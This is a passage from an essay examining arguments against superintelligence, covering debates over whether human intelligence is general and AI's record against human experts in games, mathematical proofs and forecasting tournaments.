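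| | Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Heads, tails, tails, repeated | Binary digits of pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 73% | Never learns | Never learns | Never learns |
| Laplace's rule | Learns | Learns only the proportion of heads | Stays near 50% |
| A person | Learns | Learns | Almost certainly sees no pattern |
| Solomonoff induction | Learns | Learns | Learns |

A learner is more general if it does well in more of the kinds of situation that our world contains, although no learner is best in every imaginable world. The more general learner needs some evidence first, whereas the fixed guess is right from the first flip if it is right at all. This disadvantage is small when the coin is fair, since after 100 flips the estimate from Laplace's rule will usually be within ten percentage points of one half.

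The example shows that human beings are not the most general learners that mathematics allows, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a better one. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because it would have to know what every possible program will eventually do. Critics have a better argument based on the limited time and memory of real learners.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and people only imagine they have it. His main example, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, was chess, which he said humans play badly because they don't have enough memory to explore many sequences of moves.

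Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would do well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he said that brains are roughly Turing machines, the idealised computers of mathematical theory, and so can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was also more impressed by chess than LeCun was, because people invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

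LeCun and three colleagues developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human player ever, is any good at chess. He is superb compared with other people, but it is not difficult to write a program that plays far better. They say people feel that their intelligence is general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, it has so little time and memory that it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

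That is true, but most of what lies outside the sliver is worthless. Consider a rule that says yes or no for every combination of 60 yes-or-no facts. Writing down a typical rule takes 2⁶⁰ bits, or about 144 million gigabytes, because its answers are random and follow no pattern. No brain could learn such a rule, but nobody would have any use for it. The blind spots that matter are on problems with patterns that people miss, such as chess.

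Hassabis and LeCun disagree less than their tone suggests. Both think finite minds have to specialise, and neither thinks humans are close to the best possible at everything they do. They mostly disagree about whether a range of abilities as wide as the human one should be called "general."

### Specialists that outperform people

LeCun is an awkward source to quote against superintelligence, because he says in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, that there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" to AGI because it doesn't imply that human intelligence is general. A reader quoted in the forum discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* finds it odd that LeCun denies AGI exists while saying machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent,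 since most people would call that AGI.

Goldfeder and colleagues likewise propose that researchers should aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. Such a system would be very close to superintelligence as most people define it. Denying that humans are general therefore doesn't support the idea that machines will stop at the human level. If anything, it counts against that idea, because if evolution adapted humans to a narrow set of problems, machines could probably do much better than humans on the others.

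Goldfeder and colleagues reject the idea of a single machine that is best at everything. In their example, one AI should work out how proteins fold and another should fold the laundry. A system with a fixed amount of computing power does worse at each task if it divides that power among many, and learning one task can interfere with another. Kelly makes the same point with a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none very well.

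The best protein-folding system will probably be a specialist, but a superintelligence has to beat people, not every specialised machine. Suppose one unit of computing power is enough to match the best human at a task. A machine that divided 100 units equally among 50 unrelated tasks would have twice what it needed for each. It would lose to a specialist that spent all 100 units on one task, but it would still beat every human at all 50. Tasks also overlap, so a machine that learns statistics for medicine doesn't have to learn it again for economics.

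A general system can contain specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large AI models already send each question to a different part of the network. This supports specialisation, as they say, but it makes little difference to the person asking whether one network answers all the questions or a thousand specialists do.

Whether a general or a specialised design wins may depend on cost. The physicist David Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker discussed this in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, published by Walker. Pinker asked why anyone would want one machine that could both fly people across the Atlantic and do brain surgery. Deutsch replied that washing machines once had custom-made circuits that could do nothing else, but now contain general-purpose computers, because programming a cheap general chip costs less than designing a special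 one. Pinker answered that nobody should try to play video games on a washing machine's chip. Both examples are sound, since general designs tend to win where performance is already good enough, and specialised ones where people need the most performance possible.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch arrives at doubts about superintelligence from the opposite direction to LeCun. He thinks that human minds are already as general as any mind can be. He put the idea forward in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, and explained it to Patel, in *David Deutsch*. In outline, his reasoning is this:

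1. A brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that any other computer can run, apart from limits of speed and memory.
2. People can get more speed and memory when they need them, from paper, from computers, or one day from additions to the brain.
3. So no alien or machine could understand something that people, with enough help, could never understand.

The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces Deutsch's reply that this amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. If better hardware would not help us understand something, he says, then the world is not explicable, and we might as well go back to believing in Greek gods.

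Even if all of this is right, it leaves room for an enormous gap between minds. On Deutsch's definition, the chip in a washing machine is as universal as a data centre. A clerk with a pencil can in principle run any program that a phone can run, but a billion steps would take 32 years at one step a second. Kelly, who also doubts that machines will surpass people, writes that all computers are equivalent if we ignore time and memory, but that in real life time can be a matter of life and death. A mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person does a year's thinking in under nine hours.

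Deutsch would answer that people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Nobody yet knows how to do this, and Patel said he did not accept that it would be easy. If it became possible, people who did it would be vastly more intelligent than anyone alive today, so Deutsch would be assuming that superhuman minds are possible and predicting that we will become them.

His argument about understanding is also weaker than it looks, because a person can carry out every step of a computation without grasping what it is for. In the discussion of Deutsch's book, one commenter says that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic but would have had no idea why he was doing it. The 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any flat map raises a similar problem. It relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, and although people can understand the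 strategy and any single case, nobody holds the whole proof in mind. If an important theory were like that at every level, with no short summary, a mind with a much larger working memory might understand it in a way that we could not.

Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. If he is right, apes and humans have the same general kind of hardware, yet only humans have built telescopes. Universal hardware evidently doesn't prevent one mind from being far ahead of another. To rule out a similar gap between people and machines, Deutsch must also claim that the ability to explain things comes all at once and that humans already have it in full. In the book he calls this a guess and says he assumes it tentatively. The claim is hard to test, because people would have trouble recognising an idea that no person could have.

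Patel also asked how all people could be universal explainers when more than a fifth of American adults in a national literacy survey scored at a level where they could not reliably add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that for so large a group the cause must be what people have learned and want to learn, not defective brains. He may be partly right, since about a quarter of the adults at that level were immigrants, many of whom were still learning English. But his reply also shows that universality tells us little about what people will achieve in practice, since two people may both be capable in principle of inventing a quantum algorithm even though one of them never will.

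More recently, Deutsch has described general intelligence in terms of motives. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, not turning them into actions. By that standard, a machine that cured every disease on request would not be generally intelligent if it never chose its own problems, though it could still be better than people at nearly every cognitive task.

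### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the most careful version of Kelly's argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. Goals and environments vary in countless ways, and there is no correct way to list or weight them. Anyone can invent a formula that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally reasonable formula could give a very different number.

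This is a problem for some claims about an intelligence explosion. A graph that shows intelligence growing exponentially needs a scale on its vertical axis, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is a natural one. Believers in an explosion can avoid the problem by naming something they can measure, such as how long an AI takes to design a faster chip. Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This doesn't quite avoid the problem, because a system may learn languages quickly and juggling slowly, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are important.

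Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities in ways people don't expect. It can be superhuman at one task and worse than a child at another. For example, changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can make an image-recognition program give an absurd answer. People fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a machine, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. So an AI's blunders don't prove that it understands nothing, though critics often cite them as proof. The same caution applies to successes. A high IQ score is evidence of a person's other abilities because the two go together in people, but they may not in a machine.

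They also predict that people will probably stay better than AI at some things as long as machines work differently from brains. They therefore consider a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities much more likely than AI superiority at virtually everything. It is plausible that people will stay better at some things, just as a jet flies faster, higher and further than any bird but can't land on a branch.

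The argument that an uneven intelligence can't be superior at nearly everything is less secure. Suppose a machine's lead over people varies across tasks according to a normal distribution. If the average lead is zero, the machine is better at half of all tasks. If the average lead is one standard deviation, it is better at 84 percent, at two standard deviations 98 percent, and at three 99.9 percent. The machine is equally uneven in each case. So a strange intelligence can also be a superintelligence, if its general level rises far enough and its unevenness doesn't grow as fast. Whether that will happen depends on actual machines rather than on how we define intelligence.

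A few remaining weaknesses could still matter a great deal. Suppose that a project needs 20 different skills and fails if any one of them fails. A machine that is 95 percent reliable at each skill completes the project 36 percent of the time, assuming the failures are independent. If its reliability at just one skill drops to 10 percent, it succeeds less than 4 percent of the time, and even perfect reliability at the other 19 would raise that only to 10 percent. Yet its average reliability across the 20 skills falls only from 95 to about 91 percent. The machine's owners might give the weak job to a person or a different program, but only if they knew about the weakness.

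Other weaknesses hardly matter. People are worse than nutcrackers, a kind of bird, at remembering where they buried thousands of seeds, but people still decide which forests to cut down. The fear of superintelligence, and much of the hope for it, depends on a fairly short list of abilities, including science, engineering, planning, persuasion and the design of better AI. A machine that was far better than people at all of these would change the world even if it could not fold laundry and philosophers never agreed on how to rank its intelligence against an animal's.

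## AI systems in games and mathematics

Games and mathematics offer clear tests of two bridge premises that critics of superintelligence often rely on, because a game has a winner and a proof is either valid or not. The premises are that no mind can far exceed the best humans and that no mind can exceed what a civilisation has accumulated.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second, but much of its chess knowledge came from people. Grandmasters helped choose its openings, and engineers tuned the formula it used to judge positions.

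A one-point win shows only that a machine can match the best human. Later chess programs became far stronger than any human player. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating is 2,882, while the best programs now have ratings of around 3,600. Programs earn these ratings mostly against each other, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of 700 points would mean odds of more than 50 to 1 in the program's favor.

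Critics could reasonably say that the chess program Deep Blue only applied human knowledge at great speed, but that description doesn't fit what happened in Go.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

Go is at least 2,500 years old, and professionals usually begin serious study as children. The neural network in DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned from 160,000 games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

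In October 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described its successor, AlphaGo Zero, in *Nature*. AlphaGo Zero knew the rules of Go but had seen no human games, and it began by playing at random. It learned entirely by self-play, training in which a system learns by playing against itself, without human examples:

1. A neural network takes in the board position and produces a probability *p* for each possible move, along with a number *v* between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.
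2. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations 1,600 times, guided by the network. It spends most of its effort on the moves that hold up best, and this gives it a better set of probabilities, *π*.
3. The program uses *π* to choose moves for both sides until the game ends. The rules then determine the result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to make (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* ln *p* smaller, which brings *v* closer to the real result and *p* closer to the conclusions of the search.
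5. The improved network plays the next games.

The program plays better when it looks ahead than when it follows the network's initial guess. Training brings that guess closer to the result of looking ahead, so the next search has a better starting point. Nobody has to label good moves for the program, because the rules determine who won.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had trained for months and beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours the two programs played 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won all of them. A program with a 97 percent chance of winning each game would have only about a 5 percent chance of winning all 100, so AlphaGo Zero's real advantage was probably larger. A bigger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master was first trained on human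 games and had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored some that were new to professionals. Yet it learned to play ladders surprisingly late, though a ladder is a simple chase that human beginners learn in their first lessons. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network to imitate human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but played worse.

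Both premises are therefore false in Go. Chollet can fairly reply that civilisation produced AlphaGo Zero, its chips, its learning method and the game itself. But its builders gave it no strategy, so it did surpass what people had learned about playing.

AlphaGo Zero was also a slow learner by human standards. It played 4.9 million games, which would take a person about 840 years at sixteen one-hour games a day, and professionals become superb after far fewer. Humanity as a whole has surely played many more games than that, but the experience was spread among millions of players who could pass on only a little of what they had learned, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from every game it played.

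### From beginner to champion

Programs took decades to progress from beginners to champions, but they spent most of that time below professional level.

| Game | Early program plays at about beginner level | First success against top players | Takes the title or beats a leading champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1952 | 1990 | 1994 |
| Chess | 1956 | 1988 | 1997 |
| Go | 1968 | 2015 | 2016 |

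AlphaGo first beat a professional Go player, the European champion Fan Hui, only five months before it beat Lee Sedol. Programs that learned by playing against themselves later improved even faster. In 2018 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, had gone from random moves to beating the best existing chess program in four hours of training. Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, took two hours. These times are a little misleading, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games simultaneously.

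If the best human players were close to a limit on all minds, programs' improvement should have slowed as they approached human level. In chess and Go, they passed that level without slowing. In draughts, however, Marion Tinsley, the game's greatest player, lost only seven games in 45 years. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so even a perfect player could do little better than Tinsley. How far a mind can exceed the best humans at a problem depends on how much of it they have left unsolved, and most problems people care about are much more like Go than draughts.

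Programs that play far better than people can still have strange weaknesses. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones while making distracting moves elsewhere, a tactic a human opponent would have noticed. This fits the view of AI as a strange intelligence, but it gives little support to the idea of a human ceiling, because another computer program had found the tactic after playing more than a million games in search of a weakness.

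### Fluids that reach infinite speed

Until recently a critic could say that games are toys and mathematics is a better test. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could become infinite in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the question had been open for roughly 90 years. It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.

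On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a flow can break down in this way when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. An hour of an agent's work is not equal to an hour of a mathematician's, but the total suggests that the quantity of work contributed a great deal.

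It is unclear how much OpenAI drew on other people's ideas. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that researchers at New York University and Anthropic accused the company of exploiting leaked details of their research. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

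On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, that a flow can break down with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says they used AI heavily but followed one of the paths that experts had expected to work. They computed an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Experts already knew this strategy but had not been able to carry it out.

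Buckmaster called the events of September "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say of chess and Go. Machines play both games better than people do, but strictly speaking nobody has solved either, since nobody knows how a perfect game would end. Mathematics also has no end point, because every answer suggests new questions.

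### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 50,847,534 primes below one billion, and the standard estimate is too high by about 1,700. The hypothesis implies that the error for primes up to *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*, which is about 31,600 for a billion. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it became the most famous open problem in mathematics.

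Alpöge released a proof on the same day as his Navier–Stokes result. He had worked with an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and he did not publish an ordinary paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the code as probably longer than all the Lean people have ever written.

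The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves, and several independent programs checked the logic.

The central idea builds on a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to give a simple proof of a related result about curves, which André Weil had first proved around 1940. Stepanov's method limits how many points a curve can have. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeated ones, so if it has a zero repeated ten times at every point on the curve, the curve can have at most 100 points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. According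 to Alpöge, he and Claude tried to imitate one with long chains of theta lifts, a construction that number theorists already used, and Claude suggested how long the chains should be.

Alpöge chose the problem and guided the work towards the right setting, but he also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage doesn't know how much of the success came from Alpöge's skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but guesses that it was some of both (*Initial Thoughts on RH*, 2026).

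The proof surprised people who knew the subject well. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said in October that the problem needed something beyond current AI. Tao thought people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. In March he had expected such a problem to require either a new type of mathematics or a link between previously unconnected fields. As far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics.

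### Focused waves and a changed sign

Two less famous results from the autumn of 2026 also settled old questions. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how sharply waves can focus when their behaviour is averaged over time. OpenAI's models proved it on 18 October, and the company published the proof eight days later in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

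The other result, VP ≠ VNP, shows that changing the signs in a formula can make it much harder to compute. The determinant of a two-by-two table of numbers is *ad* − *bc*, and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows and columns, each formula has about 2.4 billion billion terms. Because so many terms in the determinant cancel, a shortcut taught in first-year university courses computes it with a few thousand multiplications. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut for large tables. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes how first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of this conjecture on 23 November.

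People had posed all four questions and developed much of the mathematics around them, so unlike AlphaGo Zero, the machines did not start from nothing. These cases are still strong evidence against the second premise, because a civilisation had accumulated the relevant knowledge and used it for decades without finding the answers.

### How much still depended on people?

It is fair to describe AI as only a powerful instrument in the hands of experts like Alpöge for some of this work, but expert guidance was not always necessary. On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts. Konstantin Kakaes, in a *Quanta* article summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, counts 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

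Zador thinks AI's success in mathematics resembles Deep Blue's in chess. A proof is a path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and an AI that has learned from the literature of every field can search more widely than a person. Zador used Claude to map five Lean proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29 percent of the links between its steps crossed between fields, also the highest share. Zador, who is not a mathematician, warns that the sorting was automatic, and five proofs are a very small sample. A longer proof is also more likely to include steps from other fields.

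Even so, arithmetic makes the explanation plausible. If mathematics had 1,000 techniques and each mathematician knew 50 of them, about 400 people could in principle cover every pair of techniques. Covering every combination of five would take at least 3.9 million people, far more than there are research mathematicians. Collaborators can pool what they know, but first they have to realise that they need each other. All the pieces of a proof can therefore be in print for years before anyone puts them together.

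Another complaint is that a proof nobody follows adds little to human knowledge. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann proof, in an interview that McBurnett quotes. This is a loss for mathematicians, most of whom want to understand why a theorem is true and not only to know that it is, but it may be temporary. Within five days, researchers at Anthropic released a version with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. OpenAI's October release had included a proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since unpacked it. The complaint also doesn't support a human ceiling on intelligence, because people's struggle to follow the proof is hardly a reason to think that its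 discoverer was no more capable than they are.

### Clear rules and cheap checks

The critics' best reply is that games and proofs are unusual because their results can be checked exactly and easily. A computer can quickly determine who won a game of Go, and the proof assistant Lean can check whether a proof is valid without assessing its importance.

A perfect checker helps an AI more than it may seem. If an AI solves a problem only once in 10,000 tries on average, then after 50,000 tries it has a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success, and a perfect checker will find it. If the answers are instead checked by a judge who is right 95 percent of the time, about five good answers and 2,500 bad ones will pass, so an accepted answer has only about a 1 in 500 chance of being right. The AI could therefore be very successful with the perfect checker and almost useless with the judge,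 even though its ability is the same.

AI's record in mathematics does not show that it will do equally well in politics or medicine, and AI systems do much worse at open-ended paid work. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky asks why anyone should draw a sharp line between Go and more general problems, since human civilisation also taught itself through "a certain sort of self-play". But, as *Limits to Learning* points out, nobody can simulate the real world as exactly as a game of Go, and in real life it is often unclear who won.

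This reply, though, weakens the critics' original claim that no mind can far exceed the best humans. It makes the limit depend on feedback, which implies that AI should surpass humans wherever somebody finds a fast and reliable test. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the design of better AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). "Anything" may be too strong, since some tests take years, but a program's speed or a chip's power use is fairly easy to measure.

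### Models as libraries and markets

Most of the systems that did this mathematics are language models, which, unlike AlphaGo Zero, learn from text that people wrote. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models are therefore "cultural and social technologies", more like libraries, markets and bureaucracies than minds in the making.

Farrell and Shalizi develop the idea in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. No person can keep track of everything in a modern economy, so societies rely on summaries that leave out most of the detail. A price reduces much information about supply and demand to one number, and a census reduces facts about millions of people to a few tables. On this view, a language model is a summary of an enormous amount of writing that people can consult in ordinary language. Its answers connect the user with the people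 who wrote the text, although the user seems to be dealing only with a machine.

Farrell and Shalizi point out that training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations. Such models should therefore have trouble with anything "genuinely novel", perhaps without any visible sign.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was novel by any ordinary standard, since nobody had written one before. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres also cites, says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A defender of the theory could argue that all its ingredients had already been published, but human mathematicians also draw on published work, and nobody calls Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a summary of earlier papers. The defender's argument also leaves out that developers now train models on problems with answers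 a computer can check, and reward them for success whether or not their reasoning resembles anything a person wrote.

### Whether a student can surpass its teachers

A system can become better than the people it learns from, even if it only imitates them. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games between weak players, rated up to 1,000, and the models played at about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, much as they can in a majority vote. The gain was modest, however, and a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly surpass them.

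Practice can take an AI system beyond imitating humans. The original AlphaGo began by copying human players. In its second game against Lee Sedol, its 37th move was one it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Commentators first took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests the Riemann proof may be mathematics' "Move 37".

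The search for high-rank elliptic curves is a better case for the critics. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. Some curves have infinitely many solutions in fractions, and the rank is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record to at least 32. But these searches relied on a technique that Elkies had pioneered twenty years earlier, as *Quanta* explained in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026).

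AI systems used Elkies's technique to go beyond his results, gaining three ranks in a few months after people had gained one in 18 years. But they had not found a better technique. A new method for finding high-rank elliptic curves would be stronger evidence of invention than a curve of rank 33.

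## Tests of predicted limits in forecasting, persuasion and paid work

Games and proofs have clear right answers, so AI's success at them doesn't show how well it will do where results are harder to judge. Critics seldom say exactly what they expect AI to fail at, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor did in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accepted that AI is far better than people at chess, but expected the same to be true of few real-world tasks. They named forecasting and persuasion as two where it would not be.

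### The two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

They set no deadline, and "meaningfully" leaves room for AI to be slightly better. They also admitted that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses. Forecasters, for example, are often badly calibrated (events they call 70 percent likely happen much more or less often than that), and persuaders run out of patience.

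Both predictions fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people with AI tools will keep up with AI. The predictions also depend on their claim that human performance in these two areas is already close to the irreducible error, which is the error that remains however able the predictor is, because the outcome is partly random or unknowable.

### A biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. Forecasters often measure their errors with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true chance of heads is *p* and a forecaster always says *q*, the average score is

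*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part is the irreducible error, which for this coin is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The second part disappears when the forecaster gives the true probability. Somebody who knows nothing and says 50 percent scores 0.25, and somebody who says 60 percent scores 0.22, which is within 5 percent of the best possible score. If human forecasters are already that close to the best possible score, a superintelligence could hardly improve on them.

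This argument is better than most from ordinary experience, because the limit would come from the world and apply to any mind. But the amount of irreducible error depends on what the forecaster can observe. The statistician Persi Diaconis had a machine that tossed a coin with such a regular push that it landed the same way every time. Anyone who knew how the machine worked could predict every toss, while someone who knew only the long-run record of an ordinary coin could not.

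We can estimate a coin's *p* by tossing it many times, but an election happens only once, so nobody learns its true probability even afterwards. The most direct way to find out that people had not reached the limit of forecasting accuracy is for somebody to forecast much better.

### Where the hurricane will go

In hurricane forecasting, a limit seemed near and then moved. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow over time, so some error in any forecast is unavoidable. In 2018, Christopher Landsea and John Cangialosi of the US National Hurricane Center asked in a paper whether forecasts of storms' paths had reached the limits of predictability, since progress seemed to be slowing.

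Forecasts have improved much since then. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are, on average, as good as two-day forecasts from earlier models. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 percent at five days, and their strength about as well.

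Part of a season is a small sample, and a few unusual storms can change the averages. Still, the comparison is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The center's forecasters have used AI models since June 2025 and rank DeepMind's among their best tools, yet that model alone predicted storm paths more accurately than the forecasters did with its help.

AI has better data for forecasting storms than for forecasting politics. DeepMind could train its model on decades of detailed weather records, and the laws of physics stayed the same throughout. Elections provide far fewer examples, and voters change. The hurricane forecasts show that experts can mistake a limit of their methods for a limit on what can be predicted, but they don't show that experts have made this mistake about politics.

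### AI against professional forecasters

The newest direct comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments in which AI systems, or "bots", answer the same questions as professional forecasters. The questions cover politics, economics, technology and other subjects, and a typical one asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The organisers hide the professionals' answers from the bots. They combine the forecasts of ten professionals into one and those of the ten best bots into another.

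| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well. The scores depend on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points means the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about 22 percent higher than the bots did, and a gap of 0.26 points means a probability about 0.3 percent higher.

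Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, says the latest gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better. His p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the bots could also have been somewhat better. The individual results favoured the professionals a little more, since four of the ten beat every bot. In the spring, nine of the ten had beaten every bot, and only two bots finished ahead of the tenth.

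In the spring season, according to Metaculus, the bots lost by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and 5 points on multiple-choice ones, but won by 3.5 points on questions with a numerical answer. These differences may be luck, because there were only 99 shared questions, nine of them multiple-choice.

ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its dataset questions are about regularly published figures, such as share prices and interest rates, and suit a machine that can look up a lot of data. Its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and are often about one-off events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall.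 One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in April 2026 the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions was about 0.039, while the best AI's was 0.059, or roughly 50 percent worse.

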